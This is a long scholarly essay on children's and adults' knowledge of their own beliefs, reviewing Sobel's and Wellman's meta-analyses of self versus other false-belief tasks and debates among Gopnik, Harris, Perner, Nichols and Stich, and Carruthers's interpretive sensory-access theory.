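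Percentages also don't show whether the same children answer both questions correctly. Suppose 50 of 100 four-year-olds answer the question about themselves correctly, and 50 answer the question about another person correctly. The same 50 children may have got both right, or every child may have got exactly one right. If children apply a single concept to everyone, the result should be close to the first case, but researchers can check this only by asking each child both questions.

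Even then, children may do better on both questions because they are older. Between the ages of three and five, for example, children with bigger feet tend to have larger vocabularies, because both grow with age. So the comparison has to be between children of the same age. Some of them will still do better on both questions because they are better at following questions or at ignoring what is in front of them.

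Whether two rates of improvement are equal depends partly on the scale. A rise from 10% to 20% and a rise from 50% to 60% are equal in percentage points. But researchers in this field often work with odds, which are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. The first rise more than doubles the odds, while the second multiplies them by 1.5. Two lines can therefore be parallel on one scale and not on the other. If they cross on one scale, however, they cross on both, so a crossing is harder to attribute to the choice of scale.

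### The null result of 2001

Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, gathered 178 studies of false belief containing 591 conditions. A condition is one group of children, usually of similar age, doing one version of a task. They recorded the proportion of correct answers in each condition and looked for features of the children and the task that predicted it. In the main set of questions about other people's beliefs, children reached 50% correct at about 44 months, and the odds of a right answer nearly tripled with each year of age.

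Researchers ask about a child's own false belief only in tasks like the Smarties test, after the child has fallen for the trick. To compare self with other, Wellman and colleagues therefore matched 117 conditions that used the self question with 118 similar ones about another person, in which the child had also seen the trick demonstrated or had helped to set it up. The two sets did not differ significantly (p = .18, meaning that a difference at least this large would turn up 18% of the time if there were really none).

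They also tested whether the gap between the two questions changed with age (an interaction). The p-value was .07, above the .05 cutoff they had chosen, so they disregarded the interaction and described performance on the two questions as "virtually identical at all ages". They saw the result as a difficulty for simulation theory, though not a decisive one.

They had a good reason to pool the data. As they pointed out, individual studies often had 16 to 20 children and could easily miss a small difference. But their analysis gave every condition the same weight, however many children it contained. Many of the self and other conditions also came from different children, so the comparison can't show whether a child who passes one question passes the other. And a p-value of .07 is a poor reason to believe that an interaction is absent.

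Children's performance also varied by country. At the age when American children were 50% correct about other people's beliefs, Australian children were 69% correct and Japanese children 40%, although children improved with age at similar rates everywhere. It would be useful to know whether children in countries where correct answers about others come later are equally late in answering correctly about themselves, as we would expect if both answers depend on a shared concept.

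### Two lines that cross

Sobel thought the interaction deserved another look. He calculated its size from the published statistics as f = 0.12, which is small, but even a small effect could matter to a theory that predicts none. He searched the literature and found 917 entries, read 756 of them in full, and kept 91 papers and datasets, which covered 244 age groups or conditions.

He repeated the analysis on the 37 papers in which the same children answered both questions. He also analysed 1,231 children his own laboratory had tested between 2001 and 2012, most of them with the crayon-box task. He had excluded his own papers from the literature search, so this sample is an independent check.

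All three analyses gave the same pattern. Younger three-year-olds did better on the self question, and older four-year-olds did better on the other question.

| Sobel's data | Change in the gap with age | p |
|---|---|---|
| 91 papers, 244 groups | Explains a further 1% of the variation between groups | .04 |
| 37 papers, 70 groups, both questions to the same children | Odds on the self question, relative to the other question, multiplied by 0.94 per month | .001 |
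| 1,231 children from one laboratory | The same odds multiplied by 0.96 per month | .009 |

Of the three analyses, the one covering the largest set of papers is the least persuasive. It overlaps with the earlier meta-analysis, and the drop in p from .07 to .04 is a small change in the evidence, even though it crosses the conventional .05 threshold. Sobel added a second measure, Hedges' g, to account for sample size, and again got p = .04. But the formula he prints uses only the proportion correct and its standard deviation, so it is hard to see how it gives more weight to larger groups.

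The ratio of 0.96 applies to each month of age, so over a year it lowers the relative odds by more than a third. Half a year before or after the lines cross, the monthly ratios in the table imply a gap of roughly five to ten percentage points. A teacher would never notice a gap of that size, but a theory that children answer both questions in exactly the same way has to account for it.

Sobel also reports much larger effects of question type, including an odds ratio of 18 in favour of the self question when the same children answered both. Children find the two questions about equally hard, so this can't be the typical gap between them. It appears to be the gap the model predicts at an age of zero months, far outside the data. The problem is evident in the laboratory sample, where the corresponding odds ratio is 5, again in favour of the self question, although the children as a whole did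 slightly better on the other question (55% correct, against 52%).

The interaction shows that children improve faster on the question about others than on the question about themselves. It does not establish either that three-year-olds do better on the self question or that four-year-olds do worse on it. Wellman and colleagues described the two lines as almost identical at the younger ages, where Sobel finds an advantage for the self question.

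R. W. Mitchell and M. Neal had reported a similar interaction in 2005, using a task like the one about Maxi's chocolate. They compared children aged 42 to 51 months with children aged 54 to 65 months. Sobel wrote in a footnote that he thought the age boundaries were arbitrary and the younger group was too small.

### Why single experiments miss it

To examine why so few people had seen the pattern, if it is real, Sobel drew 10,000 random samples from his 1,231 children at each of four sample sizes. Each sample had equal numbers of three- and four-year-olds, and he analysed each one as if it were a separate experiment.

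| Children in each age group | Samples with a significant improvement with age | Samples with a significant change in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 83% | 11% |
| 60 | 99% | 15% |
| 100 | 100% | 23% |
| 200 | 100% | 44% |

Even with 200 children in each group, an experimenter would miss the changing gap more often than not. The studies that put both questions to the same children had about 35 on average. (With no real effect at all, about 5% of samples would still come out significant, so an experiment with 30 children per group does little better than chance.)

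The simulation assumes that the laboratory's children are representative, so it can't confirm that the effect exists. But it does make the failure of ordinary experiments to find the effect much less informative. It also suggests that the two original experiments disagreed about which question is harder because their samples and the gap between the questions were so small that opposite results are to be expected.

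### Switching answers and guessing

Sobel's laboratory always asked about the absent friend first and the child's own belief second. This order could have distorted the results, because a child who hears two similar questions in a row may think she should change her answer. Young children, who usually get the first question wrong, would then get the second right, while older children would go from right to wrong.

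One of Sobel's replies is that children who answered the first question correctly were no more likely to switch than those who answered it wrongly (36% and 34%). But equal switching is enough to produce the pattern. Suppose 35% of children switch, whatever they said first. If 30% of younger children are right on the first question, 44% will be right on the second. If 80% of older children are right on the first, only 59% will be right on the second. The second question would then seem easier than the first for younger children and harder for older ones, even though no child has any special difficulty with it.

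Sobel's better reply comes from the published studies. In 37 of the 70 conditions in which the same children answered both questions, the experimenters asked the self question first. If switching caused the pattern, it should have reversed in those conditions, with children improving more slowly on the question about others. Sobel analysed them separately and found the same interaction. Switching is therefore unlikely to explain the overall pattern, though it may have exaggerated the pattern in his own laboratory.

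Guessing is harder to rule out. There are only two likely answers, crayons and candles, so a child who guesses will be right about half the time. That is less often than a competent four-year-old, but more often than a three-year-old who is sure the answer is "candles". If the self question confuses more children into guessing than the question about others does, younger children will do better on it and older children worse.

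Some easier versions of the false-belief task raised three-year-olds from mostly wrong to about half right, but Wellman and colleagues argued that scoring at chance is no evidence of understanding. The same caution applies to three-year-olds' advantage on the self question. Asking each child several questions about self and several about others would help identify guessing, because a child who is guessing should give inconsistent answers. In the studies that reported consistency, groups that scored near chance did tend to be less consistent, but those figures do not separate questions about self from questions about others.

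### Whether the same children pass both

In Sobel's laboratory sample, children who correctly answered the question about themselves had 2.7 times the odds of correctly answering the question about another person, compared with children of the same age who got the question about themselves wrong. So the link between the two answers is not just a result of older children doing better on both questions.

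When Sobel allowed this link to vary with age, the self question stopped being a significant predictor. He took the results as a further hint that the two abilities develop differently, but they don't support that reading. The estimate of the link hardly changed, while its margin of error became about nine times as large, as happens when two terms in a model carry nearly the same information. The estimated change in the link with age was practically zero, so in these data the two answers are about as closely connected in three-year-olds as in four-year-olds.

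The connection is far from perfect. Going by the switching rates, about 65% of the children were right on both questions or wrong on both, compared with about 50% if the answers were unrelated. If one piece of knowledge produced both answers, they should match about as often as answers to different versions of the same kind of false-belief task. Wellman and colleagues found that when children did two or more such versions, their answers matched 84% of the time, and 81% of the time in groups with an average age under 44 months.

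That comparison is rough because the figures come from different children, and because answers match more often in a group where nearly everybody fails or nearly everybody passes. Still, the figures are consistent with the two questions requiring some of the same abilities and some different ones. Many researchers add the two scores together. Sobel had to leave out 63 papers that reported only the combined score, and another 110 that mixed it with other false-belief tasks. He asks researchers to justify combining the scores, since the two questions may not measure the same thing.

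### Early access to one's own knowledge

Sobel's first explanation of the crossing is that young children might have some privileged access to their own knowledge, which helps them with the self question. On this account, the self question later becomes a test of memory, and children find it harder to recall a belief they have given up than to work out what somebody else will think.

Sobel builds on Paul Harris's 2018 proposal that we have conscious access only to beliefs we take to rest on a correct picture of the world. According to Harris, when the picture turns out to be mistaken, we revise the belief and can then only reconstruct the original. Sobel adds that the youngest children do not realise that seeing the candles requires them to change their belief about the box.

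Taken literally, Sobel's claim can't be right. A child who still believed the box held crayons would say so when asked what is really in it, but children answered such control questions correctly 98% of the time in the main conditions of the 2001 meta-analysis. Perhaps Sobel means that the child learns about the candles without noticing that she has changed her mind. Her earlier idea might then remain intact. But most young three-year-olds get the self question wrong, so this would happen in a minority of them at most.

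The independent evidence for early access comes mainly from what small children say. *'I Don't Know'* (Harris, Yang and Cui, 2017) based its findings about early talk of knowledge on two English-speaking children and one Mandarin-speaking child. The children used "know" mostly about the topic of conversation and rarely mentioned what a third person knew. The sample is very small, but the similarity between two unrelated languages is encouraging.

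*Self‐other asymmetries in young children's talk about the mind* extends the work to "want" and "think". In both languages, children again made statements mostly about their own minds and asked questions mostly about other people's. The paper concludes that children have some form of special access to their own mental states and don't assume they have the same access to anyone else's.

Some of this pattern would appear even if children had no special access to their own minds. People ask questions of those who can answer them, and a child who wants juice has more reason to say so than to say that her mother wants coffee. A child could also work out her own mental states the same way she works out other people's, but have much more evidence about her own, just as Ryle's teacher knows more about his own excuses than about his pupil's. She would then have less need to ask about herself.

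Harris, Bartz and Rowe, in *Young children communicate their ignorance and ask questions*, describe how toddlers who lack a piece of information look towards an adult, shrug or turn up their hands before they begin to say "I don't know". These signals make it more plausible that a child can tell when she has no answer, but the self question is about an earlier answer that was wrong. Sobel suggests that children first appreciate their own ignorance and use this to learn that they can be mistaken. This is possible, but none of his data test it.

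Following the same children over several years could test whether early self-knowledge helps them understand others. Psyche's *How do we start learning to ‘read’ other people’s minds?* reports results of this kind and suggests that early metacognition may help children learn to reason about other minds. It also reports that metacognition and self-control were related over time. A child needs self-control to set aside what she knows about the box, so self-control could explain some of the connection between knowing herself and knowing others.

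### Hindsight and attention to others

Sobel uses hindsight bias, the tendency of people who have learned how something turned out to think they knew it all along, to explain why four-year-olds do worse on the self question. A child who has seen the candles may feel that she always expected them, but she has less reason to feel that her friend expects them.

Daniel Bernstein and colleagues measured this bias in preschoolers in 2007. Sobel reports that the bias correlated with performance on a set of false-belief tasks that included self questions, but not significantly with performance on a set that asked only about other people. This is the best evidence for the account, but saying "I thought there were candles" is itself a hindsight error, so the bias measure and the self questions may correlate because they partly measure the same mistake.

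The account also works only if the bias is stronger at four than at three. In 2011, Bernstein and colleagues found that four-year-olds were more biased than three- or five-year-olds, but the differences were marginal or not significant. Children keep improving at the self question throughout this period, so hindsight would only have to slow that improvement. A modest bias could do this, but so could an equally modest amount of guessing.

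Sobel's other proposal is that children's attention shifts from other people to themselves and back. Victoria Southgate argued in 2020 that infants are biased towards what other people are attending to and lack a clear sense of self. By three, children have a fuller sense of self, which might make their own mental states stand out. Sobel suggests that in their fifth year their attention returns to other people, because other people's beliefs explain so much of what goes on around them. He links this to children's growing ability, between three and four, to accept that unseen causes have effects.

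On this account, children's attention shifts from others to themselves and back within about four years. The experiments Sobel pooled didn't measure attention, so they don't show whether these shifts happen at the ages his proposal requires. He presents the proposal as speculation and allows that the small effects may reflect minor differences in the demands of the two questions, rather than a deep change in how children experience their own minds.

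Bogdan's *Why Self-Ascriptions Are Difficult and Develop Late* gives a different reason for the late difficulty with the self question. He thinks children understand other people's beliefs before their own because they can watch another person look at something and see that she is connected to it, but they cannot watch themselves believing. A child may remember the idea of crayons without remembering that she stood in any relation to it, and so may not grasp that she had misrepresented the box.

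This agrees with Sobel's results for older four-year-olds but conflicts with those for younger three-year-olds. Bogdan has a reply, since he holds that tests often credit a child with understanding her own belief when she has only recalled what it was about. A three-year-old might say "crayons" because she remembers the word. But his explanation fits the crayon box less well than the story of Maxi, whom children see putting his chocolate away. In Sobel's laboratory the friend was never in the room, so the child could not watch her friend look at the box, just as she could not watch herself.

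## One learned theory applied to self and others

Three-year-olds misreport their own earlier beliefs in much the same way as they misjudge other people's, even if the two mistakes do not fade at quite the same rate. In *How we know our minds*, Gopnik argued from this that everyone, adults included, finds out what they believe and want by applying the same theory of mind they apply to other people. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published her article in 1993 with short commentaries from philosophers and psychologists, and her reply.

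### Gopnik's argument

Set out as premises, the argument goes like this:

1. Many three-year-olds are consistently wrong about some of the mental states they were in a moment ago, and they have similar trouble with other people's.
2. At about four, children come to understand the mind as something that represents the world and can get it wrong. Their answers about themselves and about others both improve.
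3. The best explanation is that children answer both kinds of question from a single theory, and that this theory changes at about four.
4. Adults use a later version of the same theory, and use it in the same way.
5. Someone who reaches a conclusion by applying a theory has inferred it, however immediate it seems.
6. So adults infer their own beliefs and desires, and their impression of perceiving them directly is an illusion.

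Experiments support the claims about three- and four-year-olds fairly well. The claim that one theory explains both kinds of answer is less certain, because there are other possible explanations, for example that children lose the earlier belief or cannot stop thinking about the pencil. The inference from children to adults is weaker still. An adult could have learned the concept of belief as part of a theory and later begun to apply it to herself in some quicker way, as Jones's pupils do in Sellars's story.

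Gopnik's subtitle limits the illusion to "first-person knowledge of intentionality". Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean being about something, the way a belief can be about crayons. A headache isn't about anything, so Gopnik could allow that people feel their headaches directly and still hold that they infer what they believe.

A year later she and Andrew Meltzoff also claimed, in a passage Nichols and Stich quote, that our knowledge of ourselves depends as much on our experience of other people as on our experience of ourselves. If so, a child who had little chance to watch other people and talk to them should be worse at describing her own mind. If she could detect her own mental states directly, she would not need that experience to describe them.

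### Why an inference could feel like perception

Gopnik appeals to expertise to explain why people don't notice themselves inferring their own mental states, such as wanting a cup of tea. A beginner at chess works out, piece by piece, that the black king is in danger. After years of learning, a master sees the danger without noticing any inference. Adults have been attributing beliefs and desires for decades, so they may have become experts of the same kind.

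Gopnik cited research on expertise, including *Perception in Chess* (1973), according to the references printed with David Armstrong's commentary, *Causes are perceived and introspected* (1993). In that study, William Chase and Herbert Simon let players look at a board for a few seconds and then asked them to rebuild the position. A master did far better than a beginner when the position came from a real game, but lost the advantage when the pieces were placed at random. His advantage came from having learned the patterns that turn up in games, not from better eyesight.

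So a feeling of directness is poor evidence of direct access, and the everyday view of self-knowledge relies heavily on that feeling. But the comparison doesn't show that people infer their own beliefs, because direct access would presumably feel direct too. Gopnik still needs the evidence from children to show that.

Experts differ in whether they can explain what they see. A physicist can look at two problems with the same pulley in the drawing and be struck by how different they are, because different principles solve them. *Forming Impressions* calls this expert intuition and distinguishes it from expert perception. An expert can talk a novice into sharing her intuition but not her perception.

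Self-knowledge looks more like the perceptual kind. The physicist can name the principle that distinguishes one pulley problem from the other, but normal adults have no clear idea how they attribute mental states to themselves, which Nichols and Stich count among the obvious facts about self-attribution. Gopnik can accept this, since much expertise is hard to put into words. The comparison still has a gap, because the chess master is interpreting pieces that the beginner can also see, while it is much less clear what a person is interpreting when she sits in a chair and realises that she wants to go to Paris.

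### A worked example

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how people could apply one theory to themselves and others and still know themselves better than they know others.

Ann looks at a closed crayon box and murmurs "crayons". Ben is too far away to hear her, but he knows which box she saw. His theory of the mind includes the rule that people usually expect a container to hold what the label shows, so he is 90% confident that she believed there were crayons inside.

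Later, somebody asks Ann what she had believed. Suppose she has no direct access to that belief and has to use the same rule as Ben. She also starts at a probability of 0.9, but she remembers murmuring "crayons". Suppose also that this memory is 19 times as likely if she believed there were crayons as if she didn't. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability from evidence, she multiplies the odds by 19. This raises them from 9 to 1 to 171 to 1, a probability of about 0.994.

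Ann is now justifiably surer than Ben, although she used the same theory and method. She has privileged access in Byrne's sense, but her advantage comes entirely from evidence, and Ben would have been as sure as she is if he had been standing closer.

Cal, who is three, also murmured "crayons" and remembers it, but he has since seen that the box holds candles. His theory is that people's beliefs almost always match the facts, so he puts the probability that anyone believed something false about the box at only 0.001, or odds of 1 to 999. His memory raises the odds to 19 to 999, a probability of about 0.019. Cal therefore concludes that he thought there were candles in the box. He has the same evidence as Ann and uses the same rule, but his mistaken theory outweighs his accurate memory.

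| Who is judging | Probability of the belief "crayons" before the memory | With the memory of the word |
|---|---|---|
| Ben, about Ann | 0.9 | He has no such memory |
| Ann, about herself | 0.9 | 0.994 |
| Cal, about himself | 0.001 | 0.019 |
| An older child who gives false beliefs 0.05, about himself | 0.05 | 0.5 |

This sum helps show what the one-theory account can explain, though nobody supposes that children do it. More evidence should help Cal even if his theory stays the same. A second reminder, as good as the first and independent of it, would bring him to about 0.27, and a third to about 0.87. That could be why many three-year-olds answer correctly after posting a picture of Smarties or watching a film of themselves. It doesn't explain why posting real Smarties helped so little, since a child who posts the sweets gets much the same evidence as one who posts the picture.

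The example also implies that children should find the question about themselves easier, because everyone starts from the same theory and each person has extra evidence about himself. The older child in the table is at 0.5 about himself and still at 0.05 about a friend who said nothing. In the pooled experiments, though, children close to five did slightly worse on the question about themselves. A defender of the single theory would have to add an assumption, perhaps that the memory of the word fades.

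Cal may also differ from real three-year-olds in an important way. He remembers what he said and overrules the memory, whereas children who misreport what they thought tend to misreport what they said as well. If a child has lost the memory or cannot retrieve it, a faulty theory only partly explains the error.

### Sharing a concept without sharing a process

The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker argued in his commentary that special access to one's own mind is compatible with theory-theory. Even if "belief" is a theoretical term that children learn as part of a theory about everyone, it doesn't follow that a person must use the theory as a premise each time she says what she believes. "Virus" is also a theoretical term, yet a machine can detect viruses without reasoning about them. Someone who makes this objection can accept nearly everything the experiments with children show without accepting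 the argument's conclusion about adults.

Alvin Goldman, whose article on the psychology of everyday mental concepts appeared in the same issue, thought the problem lay in the theoretical concept of a mental state. If a belief is whatever has certain causes and effects, then to recognise one of her own beliefs, a person would seemingly have to know what had caused her present state and what it would go on to do. People say what they believe too quickly for that. Goldman therefore doubted that our concepts of mental states are theoretical in this way, but Gopnik's followers could equally say that the quick answers are practised inferences. Armstrong's title, *Causes are perceived and introspected*, states a way out. If people can be directly aware of one thing causing another in their own minds, then even a state defined by its causes and effects might be open to introspection.

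### Whether the evidence reaches present states

Harris objected that Gopnik's evidence concerns states the children were no longer in. He cited Inge Bretherton and Marjorie Beeghly's 1982 study of how small children talk about internal states. If a toddler says she wants juice and then drinks it, there is no reason to think she is mistaken about what she wants.

Gopnik's best answer is that the children's states were only seconds old. On the everyday view, I am an authority on what I thought before I turned the box round as well as on what I think now. The children's errors therefore count against that view, but only against the part about past states.

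Nichols and Stich develop this reply by distinguishing "detecting" from "reasoning". Detecting is attributing a current mental state to someone. Reasoning is using information about mental states to predict behaviour or other mental states, and it includes working out past states. On this division, the girl who says she thought there was a pencil in the tube has reasoned badly about herself. She may reason about herself with the same theory she uses for her friend, yet detect her present beliefs without using any theory.

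The evidence about adults' present and very recent thoughts is better. Nichols and Stich draw on a book by Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon about what people report while solving problems. In one kind of experiment, people think aloud while multiplying 36 by 24, and researchers compare the reported steps with those the calculation requires. In another, by Hamilton and Sanford, people saw two letters, such as R and P, and said whether they were in alphabetical order. When asked how they had decided, they reported running through a string of letters, such as L to T. Their response times correlated with the number of letters they reported.

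The letters example is more telling because a general theory of how people put letters in order could not include how many letters this person had just recited, even if it included the fact that people recite part of the alphabet. She needed some information about what had just gone on in her own head. This rules out the idea that people know their minds only from watching their behaviour and remembering facts about themselves, a version of theory-theory that Nichols and Stich call "crazy" and doubt that anyone holds.

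Gopnik did not hold this view. She allowed that people may detect some of their inner activity "in a vague and unspecified way", and called what they detect "the Cartesian buzz". Nichols and Stich reply that they have no serious idea what the buzz is, or how it could lead anyone to conclude that she wants to spend next Christmas in Paris. Their objection seems fair, because a buzz that accompanied every thought alike would not let a person tell a wish for Paris from a belief about the Brooklyn Bridge. The buzz would have to differ in rather fine detail from thought to thought, and Gopnik does not describe how. The letters that people silently recite do have that sort of detail, and Carruthers's later version of the theory relies on evidence of this kind.

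A defender could instead say that the theory receives information straight from the person's beliefs and desires. Nichols and Stich ask what the theory would then add. If some mechanism already has the information that I believe the bridge is eight blocks away, I can report that belief without using the theory.

### Having a thought and knowing that it is a belief

The theory may still have a role. Several psychologists' objections depend on the difference between being aware of a content and understanding that one is using it to represent something. A three-year-old who says she thinks there are pencils in the box may be directly aware of the idea of pencils and report it correctly. But she may not understand that this idea is her representation of the box, and that the box is a separate thing the idea might not match.

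On this account, the child can't yet relate an idea to a reality distinct from it. She needs that ability to answer questions about her friend's mind as well as her own, so her errors about the two are correlated even though her access to them is quite different. The account fits the experiments about as well as Gopnik's does, and still allows direct awareness of the contents of our thoughts. It also concedes something to Gopnik. If I can be aware of the idea of crayons without knowing that I believed it, then I have to acquire the understanding needed to say "I thought it was crayons", and I may acquire it by learning a theory.

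Gopnik's reply first addresses the commentators, at least a dozen including Goldman, who thought that children fail because of limits on how they process information. She was "not too perturbed", partly because they all gave different explanations. She wrote that if there was an alternative of this kind, it certainly was not obvious which.

This reply is witty but weak. The rival explanations can all be partly true, since a child may have a poor memory and also find it hard to ignore what she has just seen. They can also all be wrong without Gopnik's being right. Gopnik's stronger argument is the pattern of the errors. Three-year-olds report an earlier pretence very well, so a critic who blames memory has to explain why it should fail for beliefs in particular.

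### Children's errors about themselves as evidence against simulation

Gopnik and Henry Wellman had already used the same errors to argue against simulation theory in 1992, in *Why the Child's Theory of Mind Really Is a Theory*. If simulation theory is right, the difficult part of understanding a friend should be imagining the friend's situation. A child doesn't have to imagine her own situation, so she should make mistakes about other people but not about herself, yet children plainly make mistakes about themselves too.

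They also argued from the order in which children come to understand different mental states. If children could observe their own states directly, they should find a past pretence and a past belief equally easy to report. But if they relied on a theory that accounted for pretending before it accounted for being wrong, they would find the pretence easier.

Harris could draw a good reply from his own version of simulation theory. He held that a person who simulates has to change certain default settings, namely how things really are and what she currently thinks or wants, and that simulation gets harder the more of them she has to change. The girl who has seen the pencil no longer believes that the tube holds Smarties, so to recover her earlier belief she has to simulate her earlier self, much as she would simulate a friend. In both cases she has to set aside what she knows about the pencil,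 whereas she can recall an earlier pretence without setting aside any fact.

Harris's reply greatly weakens the argument from self-error. The argument still counts against people who combine simulation theory with perfect access to the recent past, but a simulation theorist doesn't have to assume both. The reply doesn't explain why three-year-olds had trouble with past desires, since a child who recalls that she was hungry doesn't have to set aside any fact about the world.

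Robert Gordon rejected the assumption that simulation begins with introspection. In his account, a person simulates Smith by pretending to be Smith and then making statements about the world, such as "Dewey won the election," that don't mention anyone's mind. A child who is bad at recognising her own beliefs could still do this, so her errors about herself would not be evidence that she doesn't simulate.

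Perner (1994), in *The Necessity and Impossibility of Simulation*, grants that someone can pretend to be Smith without introspecting. But to report what Smith believes, the pretender must stop pretending and move from "Dewey won" to "Smith believes that Dewey won". Following the philosophers Jane Heal and Martin Davies, Perner argues that this step requires some grasp of what one was doing while pretending. It also requires a concept of belief that means the same when I say "I believe it" as when someone else says of me "he believes it".

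### The boy who thinks he knows

Perner argued against simulation theory with a different experiment, which he and Deborrah Howes had published in 1992. John tells Mary that he will put some chocolates in one of two places. While she is away, he puts them on the top shelf. Then he goes out, and a third person moves them to the bottom shelf. The experimenter asks the child where John thinks the chocolates are, what John will say if asked whether he knows where they are, and what Mary will say if asked whether John knows.

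Five- and six-year-olds had no difficulty saying where John thinks the chocolates are, but they tended to say that John, if asked whether he knew where they were, would say no. This is odd if simulation theory is right, because a child who imagines being John well enough to think "top shelf" should also imagine answering "Yes" to "Do you know?" Simulation theorists usually explain a wrong prediction by saying that the person imagined the wrong situation, but the child's correct answer about the shelf shows that she imagined the right one.

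Gordon replied that children may think John has doubts, and that their own knowledge of his mistake may influence how they see him, especially when they are young. Perner answered that younger children worry less about uncertainty than older ones do, and readily count their own guesses as knowledge. This answers Gordon's first point better than his second. However, the influence in the second point would have to be selective, since it doesn't change the same child's answer about the shelf.

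Harris suspected that the wording was a problem, because a young child might hear a question about what John will say as a question about whether he knows. Perner and a colleague therefore tested 30 more children, aged from four years eight months to five years five months, and offered them both answers to each question, with pictures.

| Question | Correct answers from 30 children |
|---|---|
| Where will John say the chocolates are? | 70% |
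| Will John say that he knows where they are? | 33% |
| Will Mary say that John knows where they are? | 37% |

Thirteen children were right about what John would say about the chocolates but wrong about what he would say about his own knowledge. Only two showed the opposite pattern. Guessing between two answers would be right about half the time, so guessing alone is unlikely to explain the low scores. Perner also asks why Mary's question was no harder than John's, since a child using simulation would seemingly have to imagine being Mary and then, as Mary, imagine being John. He doesn't claim that his data settle this.

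Perner concludes that children don't solve problems of this sort by simulation, though he thinks that people have to simulate to solve some others. If Sven believes that all Italians like pasta, and hears that Maria is Italian, I can draw the conclusion myself and predict that he will think she likes pasta. Perner calls this content simulation. I think through the same contents as Sven, and it hardly matters that he believes them. If he only wished that all Italians liked pasta and that Maria were Italian, I could use the same steps to predict what else he is likely to wish.

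In attitude simulation, I have to reproduce the kind of state the other person is in as well as its content. Perner thinks this works for some emotions. If I imagine a seedy-looking man following me down a dark alley, my heart beats faster, and I can tell from this what someone in the alley would feel. Imagining that I put chocolates on a shelf produces no such sign of belief. I could be simulating someone who believes the chocolates are there, someone who knows it, or someone who is only pretending. To simulate a belief, I must stipulate beforehand that it is one, and Perner thinks this stipulation comes from a theory.

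This supports Gopnik more than the children's errors about themselves do, because it identifies something that requires a theory and can't be done by imagination. It is less certain how far this applies to self-knowledge. Perner's point is about imagined beliefs, where the imaginer has to decide what kind of state she is imagining. A girl who really believes that there are crayons in the box makes no such decision. Her mind must already treat the belief differently from a pretence, or she would reach for pretend crayons when she wanted to draw. She might be able to use that difference when she says what she believes, and then she would need the theory only for the word "believe".

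## The interpretive sensory-access theory

Peter Carruthers holds that the part of the mind that attributes beliefs works from what a person sees, hears, imagines and feels, whether the belief is their own or someone else's. In his view, it has no direct access to the beliefs themselves, so people can't tell what they believe from the way their own minds handle the belief.

Carruthers proposed the interpretive sensory-access (ISA) theory in *How we know our own minds* and extended it in a book, *The Opacity of Mind* (2011). According to the theory, we attribute propositional attitudes to ourselves and to other people with a single mindreading faculty, and this faculty gets all its information through the senses and the imagination, which it has to interpret.

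According to ISA, we therefore know our own minds by the same process as other minds, and mostly from the same kinds of evidence, but not necessarily with equal accuracy. In *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive...*, a 2011 online essay with replies to critics, Carruthers calls it an open question whether people are more reliable about themselves than about others. He does deny that people have a stronger kind of authority, under which others normally can't correct them about their own thoughts.

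### How one decision becomes known

Nadia is on the bus home. It passes a bakery, and she decides to order a cake for her father's birthday. On Carruthers's account, she finds out about her decision in roughly these steps:

1. The sight of the bakery, her memory of the date and her wish to please her father interact, and she decides. She is not conscious of deciding.
2. The decision has effects. One is that her brain composes the sentence "I'll order the cake tomorrow" and, instead of making her say it aloud, produces an image of how it would sound. She may also picture a cake and feel a little pleased.
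3. Her attention settles on the sentence, and her brain broadcasts it. That is, it makes the sentence available at once to many systems, such as those for memory, planning, emotion and understanding speech. The mindreading system is one of them.
4. The language and mindreading systems interpret the sentence together. They use its wording and tone, the bakery she has just seen and whatever was on her mind a moment ago. All this fits a decision better than a prediction or a daydream.
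5. The mindreading system produces the belief "I have decided to order a cake."

If Nadia's sister had said the same words to her on the phone, the last three steps would have been much the same, except that Nadia would have attributed the decision to her sister.

Traditional theories include a direct link from the decision to the belief about it. Carruthers leaves this link out, so on his theory Nadia can easily be mistaken about what she has decided. She might say the sentence to herself only to try out the idea, and then believe she has made a decision when she hasn't. His most direct evidence that people make such mistakes comes from experiments in which they sincerely report thoughts they almost certainly never had.

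Some of these mistaken beliefs would become true. If Nadia wrongly thinks she has decided to order a cake, she may feel committed and order one. Georges Rey, a philosopher who replied to the online essay, objects that very few mental states work this way. A man who thinks he is afraid of flying has not committed himself to being afraid, and would usually prefer to stop.

### Why a silent sentence is not a decision

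If Nadia's silent sentence were itself her decision, she would have been aware of deciding when she heard it. Carruthers argues that it wasn't, because a decision settles whether to do something, and the sentence doesn't settle that by itself. Once Nadia has decided to order the cake, she may still have to work out how, but not whether. The sentence leads her to act only because she takes it to mean that she has decided, and she wants to do what she has decided to do.

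Carruthers treats judgements in the same way. Nadia can say "The bakery shuts at six" to herself without believing it, for instance when repeating what her sister told her. She has to take the words to express something she thinks before they affect her plans as a judgement would. Carruthers concludes that there are hardly any conscious attitudes, and that nobody consciously decides anything. In his view, people are conscious of sentences, pictures and feelings, which are signs of attitudes.

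This argument depends on a strict idea of what a decision is. Someone could hold that a decision, like a promise, may take effect partly through the person's knowledge of having made it, and then the silent sentence might count as a decision.

*The Interpretive-Sensory Access Theory of Self-Knowledge* (Rimkevičius, 2020) reports that Tillmann Vierkant reaches the same conclusion about judgements by a different argument. He argues that conscious processes are voluntary and judging is not, so there are no conscious judgements. The second premise is supported by the fact that nobody can judge at will that it is raining. But a toothache is conscious without being voluntary, so the first premise has to be limited to conscious thinking. A person who believes in conscious judgements would reject that narrower premise.

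### What we know without interpreting

Carruthers limits ISA to part of the mind. He accepts that we know our perceptions, mental images, bodily sensations and some feelings, such as wanting or liking something at the moment, without interpretation. Nadia can know in this way that she is seeing a shop front, picturing a cake and feeling pleased, but she needs interpretation to know that she has decided to order the cake or judged that her father will like it. Carruthers thinks she also needs it to know her long-term beliefs and intentions, because we learn of these standing states from our current thoughts.

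Carruthers thinks that a person simply recognises whether a feeling is pleasant or unpleasant, but can be misled about which feature of an object pleases or annoys her.

Carruthers explains how we know what we perceive by pointing out that the mindreading system already needs perceptual information to interpret other people. To interpret a smile, it has to receive a visual representation of the smile. If it also has the concept of seeing, it can then produce the judgment "I am seeing a person smiling".

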